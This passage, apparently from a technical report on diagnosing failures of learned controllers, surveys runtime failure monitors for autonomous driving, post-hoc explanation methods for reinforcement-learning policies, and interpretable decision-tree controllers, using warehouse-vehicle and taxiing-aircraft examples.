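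An investigator can use this monitor to find which feature of the situation mattered, such as dirt near the front wheel. The evidence comes from changing one condition and watching where the aircraft went, without explaining the network's decisions. The researchers suspect that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the centre line, and they write that the shadow "seems to" confuse it. An explanation method might test both guesses, but the monitor works without an answer. All of these results come from a simulator, and a real camera could have other sensitive regions.

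### Scores for training coverage

The runway map covers only conditions that somebody thought to vary. Out-of-distribution scores are meant to be more general. They should rise as an input becomes less like the training data.

The most direct method measures how far a new input is from the nearest training examples. In the warehouse, a 900 kg load is 300 kg heavier than any load in training. Pixel distances between images are much less meaningful, so programs usually compare summaries extracted by another network, as DeepRoad does. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, rebuilt DeepRoad with 3,000 training images and averaged the distances from each new image to the nearest 500.

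SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder and doesn't involve the network that steers the car. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training only on normal driving, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy, smoothed over recent frames.

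Ensemble disagreement requires several driving networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should give similar commands for inputs where the training data largely determine the output, but their commands may differ for other inputs. The score is the variance of their outputs.

Any method can respond only to the inputs it receives. A score based on camera images would have stayed low throughout the warehouse vehicle's journey, because the aisles looked ordinary and only the weight on the forks was outside the training range.

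The engineer also has to choose a threshold. The usual way is to collect scores from normal driving and set the threshold so that only a small share ε of them exceed it. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, and uses

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(s) is the probability of a score no higher than s. In one fit, the curve had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal scores puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065.

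Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested SelfOracle on three driving networks in a simulator, over 72 runs that included darkness, rain, snow and fog, all absent from the training data. At the 5% setting, its best version raised an alarm before 77% of crashes and departures from the road, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal weather. (The paper's introduction reports a 1% false-alarm rate alongside the 77%, but its detailed results do not.) DeepRoad raised an alarm before 33% of these failures at the same setting. At the 1% setting, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate in normal weather fell to 0.2%, but it caught only 56% of the failures.

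In unfamiliar weather, only 28% of SelfOracle's alarms came shortly before a failure. The rest count as false alarms, even if the rain was unlike anything in training and the car coped with it. This kind of test measures how well a score predicts failure, not how well it detects conditions that training didn't cover.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 driving segment in 10,000 is outside the training coverage. A monitor detects 95% of these segments and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million segments, 100 are outside, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the remaining 999,900. The share of alarms that are real is

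95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. If SelfOracle kept its detection rate of 77% and false-alarm rate of 4.6% on such a journey, about 1 alarm in 600 would be real. Published tests include far more failures than occur in service, so they report higher precision than the same systems would achieve in service.

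An investigator is in a better position than an operator because she already knows that something went wrong. Suppose that, in recordings that end in a collision, a fifth of the last few segments are outside the training coverage. About 96% of the same monitor's alarms on those segments would then be correct. She still has to be careful with alarms in the rest of the recording, because a four-minute drive contains 240 one-second segments, and the monitor would flag two or three of them on average even if all were inside the coverage. If she searches the whole log for an alarm and then builds an explanation around it, she can easily arrive at a false cause.

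### Turning attention maps into an alarm

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether information about a network's decisions helps to predict its failures. It computes an attention map, a form of attribution, for each camera image. The map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. Because these values fluctuate, the program averages the maps from 20 noisy copies of the image.

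ThirdEye then reduces each map to a single score. One version takes the average value of the map, a second takes the average change since the previous map, and a third trains an autoencoder on maps from normal driving and uses its reconstruction error. ThirdEye compares the highest score in each one-second window with a gamma-curve threshold, as SelfOracle does, at the 5% setting.

The test set contained 349 failures of DAVE-2, NVIDIA's steering network, in a simulator. About a third of the failures came from unfamiliar weather and light. The rest came from deliberately damaged versions of the network driving in ordinary sunshine. Averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure, the version based on changes in the map caught 99% of failures, compared with 86% for SelfOracle. At three seconds, it caught 98%, compared with 75%. Fewer than half of each tool's alarms were correct.

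A later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), is less favourable to ThirdEye. It used much of the same data, but corrected the window lengths for each recording's frame rate and gave every method the threshold at which it performed best.

| Monitor | Failures caught, 2022 | Correct alarms, 2022 | Failures caught, 2024 | Correct alarms, 2024 |
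|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | Not tested | Not tested | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Not tested | Not tested | 94% | 96% |

On a combined score that gives more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms, SelfOracle now beat ThirdEye by 75 to 66, and the large ensemble reached 94. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. That makes it too slow for many vehicles, but the delay would hardly matter to someone studying a recording afterwards.

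SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye in unfamiliar weather but worse on the damaged networks, where it scored 57 to ThirdEye's 84. The average hides this difference, which matters for diagnosis. Attention maps seem to contain information about a faulty network that the camera images lack. But the ensembles scored between 93 and 95 on the same failures. Grewal and colleagues had trained the ensembles separately on sunny driving, so the ensembles apparently predicted these failures without access to the damaged networks, perhaps because a car drifting off course soon produces unusual views of the road.

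### Does an alarm need access to the network?

SelfOracle is a weak baseline for ThirdEye in one respect, because it uses only the camera images and not the steering commands, which any log would contain. An earlier study, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), found that attention-type maps predicted steering errors better than the images alone did, but it also didn't compare the maps with a baseline that used steering commands.

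A fairer test gives the outside monitor both inputs and outputs. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test on two networks, one that maps the lanes and one that plans the car's path. For each network, the test compared a monitor trained on its internal signals with one that had no access to them. The measure was the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5.

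| Network | Internal signals | Without internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Lane mapping | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Path planning | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For path planning, the outside monitor used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. "Failure" meant a large error in the lane map or the path, so the result may not apply to crashes. It still supports the view that ordinary records are enough to raise an alarm. Advani proposes measuring how much internal access adds to a good outside monitor, instead of showing only that internal signals predict failure.

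The same test is appropriate for robot arms, some of which run on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Designers of a failure detector that uses such a model's internal signals should compare it with a detector that has only the images, the instruction and the commanded movements. They also need to define failure, because an arm that closes its gripper beside a cup instead of around it may not exceed any limit on speed, force or position.

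When a driving system consists of modules, a monitor can check the messages between them. *EvoEye* (2026) does this in Baidu's Apollo system, looking for patterns across time and across modules. With a target of 5% false alarms, it gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds in simulated highway scenarios and 2.8 seconds in urban ones. Its errors are also used to choose new simulated runs for its training, which improved it more than adding runs at random. Designers chose the meanings of these messages in advance, so an investigator can at least inspect the messages afterwards.

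### From a crossing to the feature responsible

An alarm gives a time, but the person repairing the system also needs to know which part of the situation mattered.

| Method | What it dates | Whether it identifies the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic formula | The violation, to the nearest reading | Yes, if someone wrote that feature into the formula |
| Reachable set | The moment when the violation became unavoidable | Only physical quantities such as speed and distance |
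| Mapped boundary, as for the aircraft | The entry into a condition known to be risky | Yes, among the conditions that engineers varied |
| Distance to training data | The departure from familiar inputs | Often for simple variables such as weight, seldom for images |
| Reconstruction error | The departure from familiar inputs | It can mark the unfamiliar part of an image |
| Ensemble disagreement | The point where the networks' commands diverge | No |
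| Attention-map alarm | An unusual pattern in the network's sensitivity | The map marks image regions, but the alarm discards them |

The unfamiliar part of an image may have nothing to do with the failure. Fresh snow on a hillside can raise the reconstruction error while the network still steers by the lane markings. An investigator could replay the scene without the snow and the error would fall, but she would also have to check whether the steering changed. An attribution for the steering command could suggest which regions to alter first. This is a more modest and more plausible use of explanation than detecting that the system has left its operating envelope. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues show a map in which the network's sensitivity spread from the road to the background shortly before the car left the road. They did not test whether people or programs could use such maps to identify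 the cause.

If the system can measure the feature, the owner can narrow the operating envelope, for instance by allowing the aircraft to taxi by camera only before 1 p.m.

### Failures inside the envelope

Some failures begin inside the operating envelope. In the ThirdEye test, damaged networks caused 66% of the failures while driving on ordinary simulated roads in the sunshine they had trained in. The damage imitated common development mistakes, such as wrong labels on training images or a badly chosen learning rate. One of these networks drove straight on at a right-hand bend, and ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds beforehand. SelfOracle's score crossed the threshold only when the car was already off the road and the camera images had become unfamiliar. An investigator who relied on SelfOracle would have correctly found that the car had left its training coverage, but would have mistaken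 this result of the failure for its cause.

Training coverage shows which inputs a network was trained on, but the network can still learn the wrong response to inputs that appeared often. The runway system exceeded its 40-foot limit in about half of the runs in clear weather at 9 a.m., the hour of its training images, and it did worse when the aircraft started to the right of the centre line. He, Schumann and Yu suggest looking more closely at the coverage of the training data, the position of the camera or the design of the steering controller. In another set of runs by He, Yu and colleagues, one aircraft failed because it ran out of fuel, which no score for unfamiliar images could have predicted.

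Uncertainty scores can also miss failures. *Centaur* (2025) reports that its best score caught 62.8% of the moments when a driving planner was about to fail. In one illustrated failure, the planner was confident in the wrong path, and briefly updating the network during the drive did not change its choice. Ensembles can be confidently wrong too. If five networks learn from the same wrongly labelled images, they may all learn to drive straight on at the same bend, and their disagreement will stay low until the car leaves the road. In such cases, the investigator has to find out which features of a familiar scene the policy was responding to.

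## Explaining a learned policy's decision after the event

An investigator may want to know which features a policy responded to, what it was trading off, which moment of a long run mattered, and what would have changed its decision. Post-hoc methods exist for all four questions, but they expose different faults and need different kinds of access to the controller, some of which the investigator may not have.

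### What was it responding to?

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a single decision. A program with access to the network's weights can calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, as ThirdEye does for the steering angle. A program without the weights can cover one patch of the image at a time, rerun the policy and record how far the output π moves:

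importance of a patch = |π(image) − π(image with the patch covered)|.

Covering patches of the image could help show which feature of the red truck made LAV brake in the roundabout. Suppose engineers cover the truck's tail lights and the braking probability drops from 0.2 to 0.05, but covering the rest of the truck leaves it at 0.19. The lights are then more likely than the paint to have caused the braking, and the engineers can vary them next. However, the cover also adds something new to the image, which may itself change the controller's output. A black square near the front wheel was enough to disturb the steering of the taxiing aircraft.

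A saliency map can show that a policy depends on something irrelevant or hardly responds to an obstacle in plain view. It doesn't show how the policy used the highlighted region. A bright patch over a forklift could mean that the policy detected an obstacle or that it mistook the forklift for a shelf.

For inputs such as speed, distance and weight, investigators can use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here they divide a decision among its inputs. SHAP, a well-known method based on them, was originally a way to explain classifiers, as Saulières points out. For a policy with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

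φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the policy's output when the inputs in S have their recorded values and all the others have reference values chosen by the analyst. In effect, the program switches the inputs from reference to recorded values one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that input i makes when its turn comes. The values add up to the difference between the policy's actual output and its output for the reference situation.

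An investigator's conclusion can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is 2.2 metres from the forklift with 900 kg on its forks, and has just begun to brake. Its policy brakes later for lighter loads, but differences in load above 600 kg have no effect. The reference distance is 6 metres, and the analyst tries two reference loads.

| Inputs at their recorded values | Brake command, reference load 300 kg | Brake command, reference load 600 kg |
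|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Load only | 0% | 0% |
| Distance only | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| **Shapley value of load** | 50 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of distance** | 50 | 100 |

With the 300 kg reference, half of the brake command comes from the load, so the technicians might conclude that the policy handles weight properly. With the 600 kg reference, the load contributes nothing, which exposes the fault. Both calculations are correct, but to choose the more useful reference, the technicians would already have to suspect that something changes at 600 kg, for instance because they had checked the training records.

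The number of combinations doubles with each input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to over a million for twenty. For images, programs therefore group the pixels or sample the combinations. Many combinations are physically impossible, such as a heavy load on the forks with motor readings from an empty vehicle, and nobody knows whether the policy's output for them is any guide to its behaviour in real situations.

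### What was it trading off?

Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. A single total can't show whether a car swerved to reach its goal sooner or to avoid an obstacle. Reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward, and the estimates for an action add up to its Q-value.

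Suppose the warehouse vehicle is waiting at a crossing and can stay or go.

| Action | Collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Go | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Advantage of going | −3 | +5 | +2 |

The vehicle goes because −2 is higher than −4. The bottom row is a reward difference explanation, a term from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019). It shows that a gain of 5 in progress outweighed a loss of 3 from the risk of collision.

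Some systems have many reward types, such as an agent for the video game Dota 2 that had more than ten. The researchers therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If going also gained 1 point for battery use and 0.5 for smooth driving, the explanation would still list progress as the only advantage, since 5 is more than 3. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every listed advantage necessary, which here is the risk of collision.

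Suppose the vehicle goes and hits someone. Reward decomposition shows that the collision score was too small to keep the vehicle waiting, but not why. The −3 might come from an estimated 3% chance of a collision and a penalty of 100 points. If the real chance was 6%, the score should have been −6, which would have made the total for going −5, and the vehicle would have stayed. Alternatively, the 3% estimate may have been right and the designers should have set the penalty at 200 points, which would also have made the score −6. The chart looks the same in both cases.

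A wrong estimate of the collision risk calls for better training data or more practice at crossings, while a wrong weighting of that risk calls for a change in the reward. To tell which was wrong, the engineers can run the same situation many times in a simulator and count the collisions. If the policy estimated a 3% risk and the vehicle hits someone in about 3 of every 100 runs, the estimate was sound.

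One of Juozapaitis and colleagues' test environments, a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, was simple enough to solve, so they could check their estimates exactly. They trained one agent with an earlier method called HRA. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15 points, it kept trying to move right, into a wall, until time ran out. The cause was visible in the separate estimates, which predicted about the same treasure reward for every move, but also a gold reward for every move except the one that would take the treasure and end the game.

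HRA trains each estimate as if the agent would choose all later actions to maximize that reward type alone. The gold estimate was therefore based on the agent fetching the gold, and the treasure estimate on it coming back for the treasure, but at the wall the agent did neither. The researchers' own method updates every estimate using the action with the highest total, and they prove that it converges to the correct values for small problems where the estimates fit in a table. In the grid, its estimates came close to the true ones. Reward decomposition exposed a fault in HRA's training algorithm that could not be seen from the totals.

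The designers have to set up these separate estimates before training. If they didn't, investigators could still train new ones for the old policy in a simulator, but those would not be the estimates that produced its decision. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, at Sony, extended the approach to actor-critic methods. In these methods the value estimates guide training but a separate network chooses the actions, so a chart of the estimates explains a decision only indirectly.

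### Which moment mattered?

The warehouse vehicle drove for four minutes and chose an action many times a second, so an investigator needs some way to decide which moments to study. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS in 2018 to pick out a policy's most important moments, which it presents as short video clips. A common way to score the importance of a state s, in the spirit of HIGHLIGHTS, is the gap between the best and worst actions:

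I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

At the crossing, the gap between staying and going is −2 − (−4) = 2. In an empty aisle, where the vehicle can easily recover from a poor command, the gap would be close to zero.

The score depends on the controller's own estimates, so it can miss the moment that matters most after a malfunction. In the original warehouse collision, the vehicle had to start braking 2.6 metres from the forklift. If its Q-values came from training with loads of up to 600 kg, the values for braking then and braking slightly later would probably have differed little, because the vehicle needs only 2.0 metres to stop with a 600 kg load. The difference would have become large about 0.3 seconds after the vehicle had to start braking.

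StateMask doesn't rely on these estimates. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, that decides at each step whether to leave the policy's action alone or replace it with a random one. Training minimises

|η(masked policy) − η(original policy)|,

where η is the average total reward. The mask must also randomise at least a set share of the steps, since otherwise it could reach a perfect score by leaving every action alone. The steps that it learns not to randomise are the critical ones.

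In the game Pong, the mask could randomise the paddle's movements while the ball was moving towards the opponent, because the agent had time to recover. It left the agent's actions alone as the ball approached the agent's paddle. To test the scores, the researchers returned to recorded games, forced random actions during the steps with the highest scores, and let the agent finish normally. In all ten environments, this changed the reward more when StateMask selected the steps than when any of three earlier methods did. When the researchers used the scores to time attacks covering 10% of each game of Pong, the agent's win rate fell by about 85 percentage points. Attacks timed by the estimated value of each state lowered it by less than one percentage point. None of the earlier methods scored steps by the gap between the best and worst actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much StateMask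 improves on that score.

StateMask works without the policy's weights or Q-values, but it needs somewhere safe to try random actions, which for a vehicle means a simulator. The critical steps it identifies give investigators a place to start looking. Engineers can also retrain a policy from those steps, as Cheng and colleagues do and as *RICE* (2024) does with a version of the same mask.

The mask protects steps where the policy's action matters, including those where the action is right, so a critical moment isn't necessarily a mistake. Cheng and colleagues also warn that helpful and harmful steps in the same run can cancel out. If randomising one step loses 5 points and randomising another gains 5, the total stays the same and the mask may mark both as unimportant. This is a serious limitation after a malfunction, because the investigator wants to find the steps where a random action would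 have done better than the policy's.

### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the recorded one in which the policy would have acted differently. In the warehouse, where the vehicle was 2.6 metres from the forklift, a program might find that the vehicle would have braked if the forklift had been 30 centimetres closer, but that no increase in the load would have made it brake. Together, these results would direct the technicians to the fault even if they knew nothing about the training data.

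*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four ways of finding such states. GANterfactual-RL trains a network on recorded states to convert a state in which the policy takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches through states that the system can reach. RACCER prefers counterfactuals that are few actions away, that the policy would be likely to reach, and that don't depend on luck. One version searches forward from the current state. Another, called Rewind, goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision, which makes it the closest match to an accident inquiry.

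The researchers tested all four on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. The policy chose where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move, using 38 measurements such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather.

| Method | Time per explanation | Measurements changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond, after about 16 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
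| RACCER, original search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER, looking ahead | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER, Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as possible if it met three basic rules, such as no station holding more bikes than it had room for. The slower methods look better suited to an investigator, who can easily wait three minutes for an answer, but even the one that changed the fewest measurements changed about 12 of the 38. If the policy then makes a different choice, she can't tell which changes mattered without restoring them one at a time and rerunning the policy. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone find a fault.

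A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if an event or action had been different. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that uses a language model to explore such outcomes in a driving simulator. The model receives a user's question, such as why a vehicle changed lanes, with a text description of the scene. It then sends commands to the simulator in up to ten rounds. These commands can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle perform a chosen manoeuvre, or retrieve what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each round, the model writes an explanation based on the results so far.

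In one scenario, vehicle 0 moved to the left lane as vehicle 1 merged in front of it. A model using AXIS reported that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre and when vehicle 1 was absent. It concluded that vehicle 1 had caused the lane change. This test is similar to ROCAS's removal of the red truck, except that AXIS lets people ask questions in ordinary language and lets the model choose the experiments.

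Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios. Another language model graded the explanations against an expert's account, on a scale from 1 to 5. AXIS raised every model's average score, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. Its explanations also helped the grader predict where the vehicle was going with four of the five models, but made the grader worse at predicting the vehicle's next action with three.

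These results probably overstate how well AXIS performs. For each question, the reported score comes from the round with the best-graded explanation, which an investigator could not identify without already knowing the right answer. The models also chose some experiments badly. One tended to remove an unrelated vehicle in a late round and then base its whole explanation on that result. The simulated vehicles used search-based planners, so the test doesn't show how well AXIS would explain a neural network's decisions.

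### Removing a perception from a game-playing network

The methods so far mainly rerun the policy. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead looked inside a network to explain its failures, then edited the network to check part of their explanation. The network played CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, circular saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level.

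The network received one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory of earlier images. It produced a probability for each action and a value estimate. The only reward was for collecting the coin, so the value estimate was close to the probability of finishing the level.

The researchers calculated how much the activity in one of the network's middle layers contributed to the value estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients, which gives the attribution

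A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where A(x) is the layer's activity for image x, F is the part of the network from that layer to the value estimate, and the multiplication is separate for each unit. The program raises the activity from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up how much each unit moves the estimate along the way. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for a silent layer.

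The layer had 32 channels, and the researchers used a standard technique to reduce them to a few recurring patterns. They named each pattern after the objects in the images that triggered it most strongly, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left". They could then replay a game and see which objects raised or lowered the estimate at each step.

The network failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the character was in mid-air. The character drifted too far right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform where the character was about to land moved below the edge of the image, and the character fell short of it. In both cases, a controller that remembered the previous few images might have succeeded. In a third failure, the network pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto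 an enemy.

The researchers also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching character as a saw. Each error lasted one step and didn't affect the character's behaviour.

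To check the names of the patterns, the researchers removed one pattern at a time. If v is the direction of a pattern in the layer's activity, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

cancels any activity along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the "buzzsaw" pattern really was how the network detected saws, the edited network should hit more saws but avoid other dangers as well as before. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

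| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The predicted failures appeared, and few others did. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, probably because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because they could have proved the researchers wrong.

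The network must have had ways of detecting saws besides this pattern. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the pattern produced only about 39% of the increase in saw failures that hiding the saws caused. An investigator who found and repaired one faulty pattern in a driving network could likewise leave others in place.

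The edits are also better evidence for the names of the patterns than for the explanations of the individual failures that the researchers picked by hand. To confirm that the first collision happened because the saw was hidden, the researchers could have replayed the level without the enemy that hid it. This would have been an ordinary replacement test, but they could have used the network's internal patterns to choose which object to remove.

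Attribution is also ambiguous when two features usually appear together. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The behaviour is almost the same, but the second attribution makes the wall look harmful. Other researchers later moved the coin elsewhere and found that agents trained on the game tended to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The coin's positive attribution showed that it helped to predict success, but not that the policy was trying to reach it.

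### From a small game to a driving network

Hilton and colleagues made their network easier to study by using 5 image-processing layers instead of 12, which concentrated the recognisable objects in one layer. They also needed varied training data. When they trained networks on only 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the patterns understandable. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The networks trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation for the trend highly unproven. If the trend holds for vehicles and robots, a controller with narrow training coverage would be more likely to fail in new situations and harder to explain afterwards.

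More recent work on driving networks has mostly used internal signals to predict errors, and Advani found them less useful for this than ordinary inputs and outputs. That result doesn't show whether an edit like the one in CoinRun would help with diagnosis, because a signal can predict an error without revealing its cause.

Suppose engineers found a pattern in LAV's network that responded to both red traffic lights and the red truck. They could remove it and rerun the roundabout. If the network had been responding to the truck as if it were a traffic light, its braking probability should fall, and the edited car should also start to miss real red lights. If the probability stayed at 0.2, the engineers would need another explanation. Covering parts of the image could show that the truck's lights affected braking, but not that the network processed them the same way as a traffic light.

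### Matching the method to the fault

Few researchers have compared these methods on the same malfunctions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a comparison using deliberately broken controllers, including a cooling system whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, but has no results yet. The last column of the table below is therefore based mainly on what each method computes.

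| Question | Method | Access needed | Typical fault exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was it responding to? | Saliency map | The recorded image and the policy, with its weights for the gradient version | Dependence on an irrelevant part of the scene |
| What was it responding to? | Shapley values | The recorded inputs, the policy and a reference situation | An input that the policy ignores or relies on too heavily |
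| What was it trading off? | Reward decomposition | Separate value estimates, set up before training | A reward type with too much or too little influence |
| Which moment mattered? | HIGHLIGHTS | Q-values and recorded runs | A poor choice where the controller's own estimates show high stakes |
| Which moment mattered? | StateMask | The policy and a simulator | A poor choice at a step that strongly affects the reward |
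| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual states (EARL) | The policy, with either many recorded states or a simulator | A decision threshold in the wrong place |
| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual outcomes (AXIS) | The policies of all the vehicles and a simulator | A wrong response to another vehicle |
| What was it responding to? | Editing internal patterns (CoinRun) | The network's weights and a simulator | One object mistaken for another |

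## Controllers built to be readable

Post-hoc methods leave an opaque network in control and try to explain it afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm people, developers should instead use models that people can read.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a readable version of it, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

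An explanation may predict a model's outputs well but rely on different inputs than the model does. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. This imitation depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may never have used race. She adds that when a black box has a separate explanation, engineers who suspect a fault in the black box have to "troubleshoot two models rather than one".

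Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes necessarily perform better than readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, but three rules were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from some high-stakes uses wherever a readable model performs equally well.

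Most of her examples are single predictions from tables of meaningful data, and her claim about accuracy is mainly about such data. A driving controller, by contrast, may take camera images as input, and each action changes its next input. Her argument about faithfulness applies to controllers with little change, but her argument about performance needs separate evidence.

### A braking rule with one bad branch

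Suppose the warehouse's owner had trained a small decision tree instead of a network. This time the simulator included a few loads over 600 kg, but none over 650 kg. The tree checks the speed, then sometimes the load, then the distance to the nearest obstacle. Once the vehicle starts to brake, it brakes until it stops. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, and the owner has approved loads of up to 1,000 kg.

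| Speed | Load | Brakes within | Training examples | Longest stopping distance for approved loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 m/s | Any | 1.4 m | 81,400 | 1.6 m |
| Over 1.5 m/s | Up to 600 kg | 2.2 m | 118,540 | 2.0 m |
| Over 1.5 m/s | Over 600 kg | 2.3 m | 60 | 2.8 m |

The vehicle again approaches the forklift at 2 metres per second, carrying 900 kg on its forks. At 2.6 metres, where it has to start braking, the tree compares the speed with 1.5 metres per second, the load with 600 kg and the distance with 2.3 metres, and the vehicle drives on. It brakes at 2.3 metres and hits the forklift.

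The investigator can trace this to the bottom row, which only 60 of 200,000 training examples reached. The threshold was right for those 60, because a 650 kg load needs 2.1 metres to stop. But the branch has no upper limit on load, so the tree applied the same threshold to a 900 kg load.

She changes 2.3 metres to 3.0, and the vehicle now stops 40 centimetres short of the forklift. She also knows that her edit affects only speeds over 1.5 metres per second with loads over 600 kg. Retraining a network could alter its behaviour in any situation. With a 650 kg load, however, the vehicle now stops almost a metre earlier than it needs to.

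The training counts would not have led her to every fault. The top row has 81,400 examples but has a similar fault, because a 1,000 kg load moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.6 metres to stop and the tree brakes at 1.4 metres. She can find this fault before it causes an accident by comparing each threshold with the stopping-distance formula. Replaying the original collision would not have revealed it, but a test at lower speed with a heavy load would.

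Keeping a tree small can also remove the branches that matter most in rare situations. Rudin describes a common way to learn compact rules, which is to minimise

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra branch must correct at least 1% of the examples. The heavy-load branch covers only 0.03% of them, so this method would delete it even if all its decisions were right. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove the parts of a tree that the policy visits least, but warn that some rarely visited parts are crucial. Their program reruns the policy after each round of cuts and rejects cuts that lower the reward too much. This check would protect the heavy-load branch only if the test runs included heavy loads.

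### Copying a network into a tree

Engineers often find it easier to train a network first and then copy it into a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known method for doing this.

1. The network controls the system, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
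3. The tree takes control. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, and the program records what the network would have done in each of them.
4. The program fits a new tree to all the records so far, then repeats step 3. At the end, it keeps the tree that performed best.

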